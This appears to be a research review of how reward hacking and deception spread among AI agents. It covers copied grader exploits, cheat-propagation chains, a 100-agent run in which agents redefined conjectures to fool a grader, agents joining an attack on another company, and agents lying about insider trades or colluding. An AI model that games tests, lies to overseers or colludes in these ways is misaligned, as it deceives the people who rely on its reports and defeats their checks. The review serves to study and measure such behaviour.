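| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Six of the eight open models stayed below 1%. The cheat that stopped the tests early spread less, reaching at most 28% in any model.

The targets rarely came up with these cheats themselves. When Hu and colleagues used teammates that had skipped one of the two training stages, and so rarely cheated, no target cheated on more than about 2% of problems. The high rates in the table therefore come from what the teammate supplied.

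However, nobody told the targets not to exploit the grader, whereas Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule when they cheated. The targets' instructions asked them to solve the problem and explained that the test software would load any extra files they created. Some targets may have taken the teammate's support file for a standard part of the team's setup, which is a less serious failing than breaking a known rule.

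For the last column, the researchers showed the target the test results after a failed first attempt and allowed up to eight rounds of revision. GPT-5.5 had almost never copied a cheat on its first try, but it cheated in about a quarter of these cases. Part of that rise is expected, because eight rounds give an agent more chances to cheat than one. The GPT-5.5 figure also varied a lot between repeated runs.

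The apparent fall for Opus 4.7 occurs because problems on which it cheated successfully at the first attempt never reached the revision stage. The last column therefore leaves out most of the problems on which it was most likely to cheat.

Failure alone probably does not explain the cheating. In a related experiment, targets that worked from an honest agent's plan and could also revise after failing cheated on at most 1% of problems. That experiment did not include GPT-5.5, the model whose behavior changed most.

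### When cheating fades and when it grows

Hu and colleagues then built chains of six agents that all ran the same model. The first agent saw the trained teammate's solutions. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's solutions that had passed the flawed grader, whether or not those solutions were honest.

On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as the chain went on. Other chains used problems that a model could solve honestly at most half the time. In these chains, the support-file cheat remained common in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 long after the original teammate had gone. The early-stopping cheat persisted in Opus 5 and became more common along the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains.

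A short formula, the propagation factor, explains why difficulty matters:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ (theta) is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of its examples is a cheat, and u is the chance that an agent's work passes when none of its examples is a cheat.

If a small share x of the solutions in circulation are cheats, an agent that sees k solutions has a chance of about k × x of seeing a cheat. An agent that sees one then cheats with probability θ, so about k × θ × x of all attempts produce a new cheat. These cheats join the other passing solutions, which come from a share of about u of all attempts. Cheats then make up about k × θ × x / u of the pool the next agent draws from, which is R = k × θ / u times their previous share. Cheating grows from a small start if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

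For example, suppose agents see five examples and have a 10% chance of copying a single cheat, so k × θ is 0.5. If they succeed without cheating on 40% of problems, R is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and a 1% share of cheats would grow to nearly 4% after six steps. If the problems are easier and they succeed on 80%, R is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and the same 1% would shrink to about 0.06%, even though the agents are just as likely to copy a cheat.

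The formula relies on several assumptions:

- Each agent draws its examples independently and at random from the previous agent's passing solutions.
- Agents never use the cheat without having seen it.
- The chance of cheating depends only on how many examples are cheats, and it stays the same along the chain.
- Cheats are still rare. Once they are common, they can spread even if R is below 1, because an agent that sees several may be much more likely to copy them.

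The third assumption failed. As the early-stopping cheat passed along the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, agents added code comments justifying it, and these comments became more frequent and more persuasive. On hard problems, R was 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) for cheats with such comments and below 1 for cheats without them. Someone who had measured only the original cheat, without comments, would have predicted that it would fade.

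The later version also spread better to other models. With five examples, Qwen3-235B copied the original early-stopping cheat on 12.1% of problems and the version from the end of a Gemini chain on 66.9%. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 15.2% and 41.1%. GPT-5.5 still copied the later version less than 2% of the time.

Hu and colleagues tested the formula more directly by adding honest solutions to the hard-problem chains. They calculated that cheating should stop growing once honest additions made up about 53% of the candidate solutions. Cheating grew without any additions, persisted when they made up 36%, and faded at 53% and 69%. Each level had only three chains, but the researchers changed the mix themselves, so this is better evidence than a correlation between difficulty and spread.

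A reviewer who removes cheats from circulation should have a similar effect. In the example with an R of 1.25, growth stops if the reviewer lets cheats through less than 80% as often as other passing work. With an R of 3.40, the threshold is about 29%. This applies only if rejected cheats disappear from view. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them in the shared record, where about a third of the agents that saw one went on to cheat.

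Behavior can also spread less when it has to pass through an intermediary. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and pass on. The researchers chose messages for their ability to spread and planted them in one member of a six-agent coding team. The ideas still spread much less when that agent could contact only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions prevented nearly all of the spread.

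### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

In most of these experiments, researchers arranged for the first cheat, but in September 2026 Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described cheating that nobody had arranged. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, they had 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 mathematical conjectures. They told the agents not to cheat and warned that any agent that tried to bypass the checks would get no credit. Agents could send private messages and post on a bulletin board, and a shared library published every proof that the grader accepted.

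In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it change a conjecture's meaning so that the proof became trivial. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how other agents learned the method by studying the false proofs in the library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

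Fourteen agents cheated, including five that at first held back. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. One objector audited the library and privately warned three others. Another confirmed that the flaw worked but, instead of using it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others staged a boycott, proposed technical fixes or demanded that the organizers reopen the problems. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove false proofs, and nobody read the complaints while the experiment ran.

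The speed makes the cheating look more contagious than it was. Each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof, so 14 agents could finish the set by claiming only two or three problems each. Most of the 62 agents that never noticed had no chance to copy the cheat or refuse. Of the 38 that did notice, 14 (37%) cheated and 24 refused. These counts don't establish The Next Web's conclusion that the instruction not to cheat failed entirely, because nobody knows how many agents would have refused without it.

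The agents' stated reasons fit more than one explanation of peer influence. The library gave agents a working way to cheat. One agent that changed its mind had seen others go unpunished and reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff," so it seems to have decided that cheating was less risky. Others gave up on honest work because cheats kept claiming problems before the honest agents could finish, so they may have been responding to competition more than to a norm of cheating.

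A single run like this can show that cheating can start and spread without anyone planting it, even when the instructions forbid it, and that some agents will object without being asked. But it had no comparison group without a shared library, so we can't tell how much of the cheating was due to peer influence. All 100 agents ran the same model and faced the same flawed grader, so several might have found the flaw independently.

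The Next Web reports that the behavior recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely. But repeating the same setup does not show how much peers influenced the behavior. The researchers could estimate this by hiding the library from a randomly chosen half of the groups and comparing them with the rest.

A much larger share took part in an attack on another company in July 2026. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a secret message board joined the attack. The share may be high partly because, as Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

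### Why the same models rank differently

Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats more often than any other model when Hu and colleagues supplied ten examples. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments or after Ozer's scripted teammate admitted cheating. None of these studies tested both versions, so the difference could come from the models or the experiments.

Tests of models working alone help separate these possibilities. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) gave 44 model versions the same 20 impossible tasks as in the experiment with the scripted teammate. Each version made 60 attempts, and the versions cheated in 64% of all attempts.

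Ranking some models by how often they cheated alone gives almost the opposite order from ranking them by how often they copied a teammate's cheat. GPT-5.5 cheated in all 60 attempts alone but hardly ever copied a teammate's cheat on its first try. Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 73% of attempts alone but copied in less than 4% of cases. Opus 5 cheated in only one of 60 attempts alone but copied the support-file cheat on 15% to 17% of problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash did both often, cheating in 100% of attempts alone and copying in up to 77% of cases.

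#### Version

Differences between experiments probably don't explain the drop between Claude versions, because it appears within two of them. In one, which used the same problems and the same ten examples for both models, the copying rate was 84.9% for Opus 4.7 and 17.4% for Opus 5. In the other, where models worked alone, Opus 4.8 cheated in 70% of attempts and Sonnet 5 in 80%. Opus 5, the next version tested, cheated in 2%, and the three Claude versions after that never cheated.

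The reason for the change is less clear. Ozer, Demir and Akbas suggest that developers may have trained newer models against reward hacking, but also that newer models may be better at recognizing a test. If test recognition is the reason, low rates in experiments are weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

A low cheating rate for one version of a model is also a poor guide to the next version's rate. When the researchers predicted each version's rate from the average of the other versions in its family, they were off by an average of 23.5 percentage points, compared with 26.8 points when they ignored the family.

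#### Task and instructions

The type of task also matters. *Criminal Career Patterns* found a high rate of cheating in Opus 4.8, but *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested the same version on other coding tasks and concluded that recent Claude models had overcome earlier problems with reward hacking. Unlike the impossible tasks, most coding tasks can be passed honestly.

The studies also counted different acts as cheating. On the impossible tasks, nearly every agent that cheated special-cased the faulty test. Hu and colleagues looked only for tricks that interfered with the testing itself, so they would not have counted special-casing. GPT-5.5 could therefore be very willing to cheat in one of these ways and unwilling to cheat in the other.

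Opus 5.5 also had clearer reasons not to cheat than Hu's targets did, because Vaid's and Ozer's instructions both included explicit prohibitions. An agent that follows explicit rules but has no general objection to exploiting a grader could behave well in both experiments and still copy a teammate's support file when no rule forbids it. Nobody has tested Opus 5.5 in that situation, and the results for Opus 5 are a reason not to assume that Opus 5.5 would never copy the file.

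#### Ability

A model may fail to copy a cheat because it cannot work out how to use it. This is a plausible explanation for many of the smaller open models, and Hu and colleagues caution that low copying does not necessarily mean good alignment. Inability is an unlikely explanation for Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, so it evidently understood the problem.

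Greater ability can also make a model look more honest in Hu's results. A solution that contained the copied trick but also solved the problem passed the stricter grader, so it did not count as a cheat. A model that solves most problems therefore has fewer chances to be counted as cheating. This may account for part of GPT-5.5's low rate, and its behavior after failed attempts suggests that it is more willing to cheat than that rate implies.

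Ability does not explain who cheated on the impossible tasks. In about 99% of the attempts that involved cheating, the agent's code passed the four correct tests and also included something to satisfy the faulty one.

#### Type of exposure

Hu and colleagues also had the trained model that favored the support-file cheat give other agents a written plan, or share a memory of past solutions and test results with them. The table compares the cheating rates. For code examples, it shows the condition with three examples, and for plans, it counts only the target's first attempt.

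| Target model | Code examples | Written plan | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 12.9% | 0% |

Llama never copied the cheat from code but had the highest rate of cheating when following a plan. Llama's rate rose to 40.9% when it and the planner could both revise their work after failures. Evidently, Llama could use the cheat and would do so when a plan described it explicitly. Gemini 3.5 Flash readily copied the cheat from code but rarely followed a plan to cheat. Ranking the models by only one of these columns would be misleading about which ones spread cheating.

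A model may also resist one kind of influence but be open to another. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a planted enthusiasm for whale welfare but not an ideology of AI supremacy.

#### The model and the group

In a study of models working alone, differences between versions explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the agent together explained about 5%. This is good evidence that versions differ in how readily they cheat. But every task was a short, impossible programming problem, and the models worked without peers, so the study could not measure how much the group matters.

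Being in a team seems to have little effect on cheating unless a peer contributes something. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, compared with 77.5% when it worked alone under similar pressure. But the model Vaid used most often rarely cheated alone and nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. Testing a model alone can show how often it starts cheating, but can badly underestimate how often it will cheat after others do.

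The propagation factor depends on both the agent's behavior and the team's design. How readily an agent copies cheating and how often it succeeds honestly depend on the model and the task, while the team's design determines how many examples of cheating the agent sees. Cheating can therefore spread in one team and die out in another, even when both use the same model.

Researchers could find out which explanation matters most by running Opus 4.7, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 through both kinds of experiment, with and without an explicit rule against exploiting the tests. The first step, testing Opus 4.7 alone on the tasks from the 44-version study, would cost about $3 at that study's average of about five and a half cents per attempt.

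## Whether deceptive examples make a model lie more

Most experiments on peer influence among AI agents count cheated tests rather than lies. An agent can cheat and still tell its user that it did, as one did in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues. Lies are harder to score because researchers also have to establish what the model takes to be true.

Researchers have put bad answers in models' prompts, trained models on bad answers, and observed agents lying to managers and to one another. None of these studies directly tests whether seeing a peer lie makes an agent lie. The closest ones suggest that bad examples can greatly change how some models behave without affecting others, and that how a prompt presents the examples matters as much as their content.

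### How examples change a model's answers

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed while people use it. The model writes by repeatedly estimating what text is likely to come next, given everything before it. In-context examples add to that earlier text but don't change the weights, so they don't affect a new conversation that doesn't include them.

A run of deceptive examples might make a model more likely to deceive. If a speaker has answered eight questions falsely, a ninth false answer fits the pattern better than a true one. Training that rewards honesty has the opposite effect, and the outcome depends on which influence is stronger.

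Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this as weighing evidence. In their account, the model starts with some odds that it should answer as a certain character, and each example that fits the character raises those odds:

log odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the logarithm of the starting odds, N is the number of examples, and γ (gamma) is the strength of the evidence. α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, makes each new example count for less than the one before.

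Suppose the starting probability is one in a thousand (b = −6.9), γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The probability of answering in character is then about 5% after 16 examples, 52% after 49 and 96% after 100. A researcher who stopped at 16 examples might conclude that the examples have almost no effect on the model.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. They showed it up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or another character would, then asked whether it would say a new statement. The right answer for the character was "yes" and "no" equally often, so the model could not succeed by always agreeing. Its answers followed the predicted S-shaped curve. On data not used to fit the formula, the correlation between the predicted probabilities and the model's actual ones was 0.98.

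Under the formula's assumptions, an honest example cancels a dishonest one, so a prompt with equal numbers of each should leave the odds unchanged, however long it is. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, because all their examples fitted the character. A real model might instead treat the speaker as someone who lies about half the time.

### A task, a character or a norm

A model could learn several things from the same deceptive examples. It might learn a task, meaning the kind of output the prompt calls for. Bigelow and colleagues also showed their model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive," "neutral" and "negative" deliberately swapped, and it learned to apply the swapped labels. A model that gives wrong answers after reading wrong answers may likewise be producing what the prompt seems to call for, and we would then have no reason to expect it to lie about anything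 else.

The model might instead learn a character, the sort of speaker whose words it is writing. Someone who lies about investments may well lie about a missed deadline, so in that case dishonesty should spread to unrelated subjects.

The model might instead learn a norm, which is how Gino and colleagues explained their classroom results. The examples would then have to come from others, and their effect should depend on who those others are.

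The S-shaped curve doesn't show whether the model learned a task or adopted a character, because the swapped labels produced much the same curve as the personalities. A better test is whether bad behavior spreads to subjects that aren't in the examples, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers at a time about money or extreme sports. The same answers appeared either as an assistant's replies to earlier questions, with a space for the next reply, or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. Another model scored the replies, and people who labeled a sample without knowing the conditions found much the same difference.

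With the documents, under 1% of replies were seriously misaligned. With the earlier replies, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for money and 32 points higher for sports. It was higher for all ten sets of examples in each subject, and the difference was about as large on 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime. In one case, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their existing social support.

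A further experiment varied the presentation of one set of financial answers.

| How the answers appeared | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's past replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Reading bad answers had almost no effect here unless the model had some reason to treat them as behavior to continue. The instruction to continue was not enough by itself either, since it produced no misaligned replies when the documents contained safe advice.

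The spread to unrelated questions is evidence that the model learned more than a narrow task, such as "give reckless financial advice." It may have learned a character, or it may have learned a broader task, such as "answer everything recklessly." Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of what they found.

The results fit the norm explanation less well. The same questions and answers had no effect when the prompt labeled them as cases involving third parties. If Gemini had been learning what others do, the examples should have had at least as much effect under this label as under the others. But the third parties had no connection to the model, and a teammate's example might have more influence.

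The source of the bad answers also affected Grok 4.1 more than Gemini. With an instruction to continue, Gemini became misaligned about equally often whether the answers appeared as its own earlier replies or as a software tool's output. Grok gave misaligned replies 35% of the time for finance and 19% for sports when the answers appeared as its own, but less than 2% of the time when they came from a tool. Agents often read teammates' messages through a tool, so those messages might influence Grok less than its own past behavior does.

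GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, and several smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight financial examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. The effect therefore does not always rise with the number of examples, so a formula that fits a small model well may not fit a larger one that can recognize what is in its prompt.

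None of this directly measures lying. The examples were mostly reckless advice, and so were many of the resulting replies. Liu and colleagues' closest approximation to dishonest examples was a set of answers that stated false beliefs. Presenting these as earlier replies instead of documents raised Gemini's rate of misaligned replies by 16 points, about half as much as the reckless advice did. The assistant in those examples may have been mistaken rather than lying, so even this set did not clearly show the model examples of deception.

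Liu and colleagues did not deliberately vary the share of bad examples, but it differed between subjects in one of their experiments. For each question, a search tool retrieved eight documents from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. About 26% of the retrieved documents on finance were harmful, compared with 46% of those on sports. With an instruction to continue in the documents' style, 19% of answers to finance questions were unsafe, compared with 55% for sports. The larger share of bad examples may have caused the difference, but so may the subject. Either way, bad examples had an effect even when they were in the minority, which would be unexpected if honest examples cancelled out dishonest ones.

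### Training on bad examples

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights, so the effects persist in later conversations even when the examples are absent. Researchers first found emergent misalignment through fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

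In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary set of training examples, then tested the models for dishonesty. The test asks a factual question neutrally and again under pressure to say something else. A model that contradicts its neutral answer counts as dishonest. When the wrong answers equaled 1% of the ordinary data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% from its original level, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 8%.

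The 25% and 8% figures are relative falls in a score, not the share of additional cases in which the models lied. If the result holds up, it is surprising partly because the models became less honest after training on wrong medical answers rather than on examples of someone knowingly lying.

A second test gave less consistent results. A model counts as deceptive in this test if its final answer contradicts both its own reasoning and its neutral answer.

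| Wrong medical answers, relative to ordinary data | Deceptive answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Deceptive answers, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | | 30.6% |
| 50% | | 26.7% |

Deception rose fairly steadily in Qwen but showed no clear trend in Llama. Each percentage appears to be based on about 180 scored answers, so Qwen's rise from 18.9% to 25.0% means 11 more deceptive answers. If the answers are independent, chance could easily produce differences of up to about nine points. The table therefore gives little support to any precise threshold, whether 1% or 30%.

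Other work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model and on how long training lasts. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. It tended to appear after a model had nearly finished learning the intended task. When they trained models on medical data, stopping early avoided the spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

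A model that passes an honesty test after training may still have learned to be dishonest in some settings. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained on a mix of bad and harmless examples. They behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the questions included cues from the bad training examples. In-context examples might work partly as such cues, bringing out behavior the model had already learned in training.

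Training can also make models more honest. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, fine-tuned seven open models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie. They then tested the models on simulated insider trading, which was not in the training data. The share of teams that lied and kept lying fell from 62% to 30%.

### Lying in groups of agents

The same study compared agents working alone with agents working in teams. An agent managing a company's investments learns privately of a coming merger, which it may not legally trade on. It decides whether to trade and reports its reasons to a manager, who then asks directly whether it knew about the merger. In the team version, one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and a third makes the trade and reports to the manager.

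When instructions emphasized ethical behavior, 7% of agents working alone traded, lied in the report and kept lying when questioned, compared with 37% in teams. Much of this gap came from the scenario with the greatest pressure, which Onyame and colleagues call existential. Their figures imply that the rates in that scenario were about 9% alone and 80% in teams, and averaged roughly 6% and 26% in the other four scenarios.

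Across all the instructions, the rate rose from 31.0% to 62.2%. Breaking this into steps shows where the increase came from.

| | Alone | In a team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the private information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Lied in the report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept lying when asked, among those that lied | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Once an agent had made the trade, it nearly always lied about it, whether or not it had teammates. If teams had traded as often as they did but lied about it only as often as lone agents, about 60% of teams would still have traded and lied. So about nine-tenths of the increase in lying came from more teams making the trade. Teams may be worse at resisting a profitable trade without being much more willing to lie.

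Being in a group is also different from seeing a peer lie. The team version added a division of labor, a colleague's recommendation and more discussion before the decision. The agent that traded may have treated the trade as less its own responsibility because another agent had proposed it, or may have treated the recommendation as an instruction. Some teams agreed on cover stories, so the agents could influence one another's lies. But a test of contagion would need to plant a liar in some teams and an honest agent in others, and the researchers did not do this.

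In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents running gpt-5-mini competed for resources and announced whom they planned to attack on the next turn. The share of false announcements was 44% without permission to lie and 65% with it. The share in which an agent named one target and then attacked another rose from 17% to 34%. Promising peace and then attacking remained rare, at 2% of announcements or less.

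Some of these false announcements were probably not lies, because agents announced their plans a turn in advance and might have meant them before the situation changed. The increase with permission is better evidence of deliberate deception, because agents in both conditions could change their minds. But the permission came from the experimenter's instructions, so the increase shows that models respond to what the rules allow, not that they respond to their peers.

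Another condition in this study comes closer to testing peer influence. Some agents saw a summary of how truthful each neighbor had been. Because so many announcements were false, the summaries showed these agents that others lied, yet the overall rate of lying stayed largely unchanged. Seeing that others lied may have had no effect. But the agents' own records were visible too, which gave them a reason to be honest and could have canceled any temptation to copy their neighbors.

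Permission to deceive may have even less effect where lying is already common. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived more than 84% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception. Allowing deception increased its density in GPT-5's bids but did not help agents win.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a third setting, simple games in which players announce a move and then choose one in private. In 56.6% of cases, the models chose a different move from the one they had announced. The average rate differed by only about one percentage point between groups of three and groups of five.

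This is weak evidence against contagion because each game lasted one round, so a model read the other players' promises but never saw whether they kept them. Larger groups gave it more promises to read but no examples of broken ones. Shi and colleagues also assigned the announcements, so a model that chose a different move was breaking a promise it had not chosen to make. In most of these cases, its written reasoning showed no sign that it knew it was breaking a promise.

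### Agents that receive misleading messages

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reply to dishonest peers. The study analyzed 2,583 emails from simulations in which agents running 13 different models competed to sell goods from vending machines for a year. The agents' instructions did not mention deception or collusion, but 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices.

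The odds that an agent's next email to a competitor was misaligned in this sense were 1.65 times as high (95% interval 1.25 to 2.18) if at least one of the last five emails from that competitor was misaligned. An agent that would otherwise send such emails 12% of the time would then send them about 18% of the time. Comparing each agent only with itself lowers the odds ratio to 1.42 (1.06 to 1.89), so differences between agents explain part of the association but probably not all of it.

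The remaining association could exist even if lying isn't contagious. Proposing a price-fixing plan to a competitor and agreeing to one both count as misaligned, but neither has to involve a lie. Two agents disputing a delivery may both make false claims because the facts are confusing. An agent might also believe a competitor's false claim and repeat it, which would spread the falsehood without making the agent more willing to lie.

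False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, and many may have been mistakes. The main analysis found no confirmed intention to mislead among the 131 that came with a record of the sender's reasoning. These records were summaries, so they may omit some intentions. But agents also made false claims about payments they could have checked in their own bank records, which looks more like carelessness than strategy.

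The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days over the year, and they fell within individual agents too. If misleading emails had strongly encouraged more of them, they should have become more common. Competitors may have influenced one another's replies, but the effect did not build on itself.

Li and colleagues also checked whether agents were more or less likely to mislead a competitor when both ran models from the same company. The result depended on which AI judge classified the emails. The main judge's labels gave an odds ratio of 1.12 (0.74 to 1.68), while an OpenAI judge's labels gave 1.71 (1.15 to 2.55). Even if the judges had agreed, a comparison of whom agents mislead could not show whose lies they copy.

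Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, varied the peers. Groups of three agents played games in which each could cooperate with the others or exploit them. In some groups, all three had the same neutral instructions to compete. In others, one agent was neutral, one was told to value cooperation and honesty, and one was told to win by any means, lying if necessary. The researchers gave the neutral agent a personality questionnaire before and after the games.

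In Llama-3.3-70B, agreement with Machiavellian statements rose by 6 percentage points after games among neutral players and by 36 points after games that included the malicious player. In DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose by 14 and 25 points respectively. Agreement fell by 8 or 9 points in Qwen2.5-72B after either kind of game and barely changed in gpt-oss-120b.

This is the best evidence that a bad peer can change how a model presents itself, though again only for some models. But the malicious player also betrayed the others in the game, so its lies may not have caused the change. An agent that had just lost to a ruthless opponent might also endorse ruthless statements because they now describe the game it is in. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether these agents later lied to anyone.

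### The same lie from different sources

No published study appears to have shown models the same lie, attributed to a teammate, an outsider or no one, and then measured whether they lied to their users. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Each agent could run a backup that fails, under instructions that reward a reassuring report, and its user could then ask whether the data are safe. A copy of the agent with no reason to hide anything would answer the same question, to confirm that the model understands that the backup failed.

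Before answering, the agent would read a short record in which an assistant tells a different user that a failed delivery arrived on time. The researchers would change only the name on the record. Using a different subject would help separate a general willingness to lie from copying a particular sentence. The three accounts of what a model learns from examples lead to different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

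| Who told the lie in the record | If the model learns a task | If it learns a character | If it learns a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | More lying | Little change | Little change |
| The model itself, earlier | More lying | More lying | Little change |
| A teammate | More lying | Little change | More lying |
| A member of a rival team | More lying | Little change | No change or less lying |

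Each version would need a matching honest version, in which the assistant admits that the delivery failed. With one more group that reads no record, the experiment would have nine conditions. Detecting a rise in lying from 10% to 20% would take about 200 agents per condition, or 1,800 in all.

Every agent would have the same failure, which it could hide, so a peer could not increase lying just by encouraging more misconduct, as may have happened in the trading teams. The researchers would also need a model that sometimes, but not always, lies in this situation.

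A follow-up could show each agent eight records and vary how many contain a lie. If honest and dishonest examples cancel out, as the formula from Bigelow and colleagues implies, an agent shown four of each should lie no more often than an agent shown no records.
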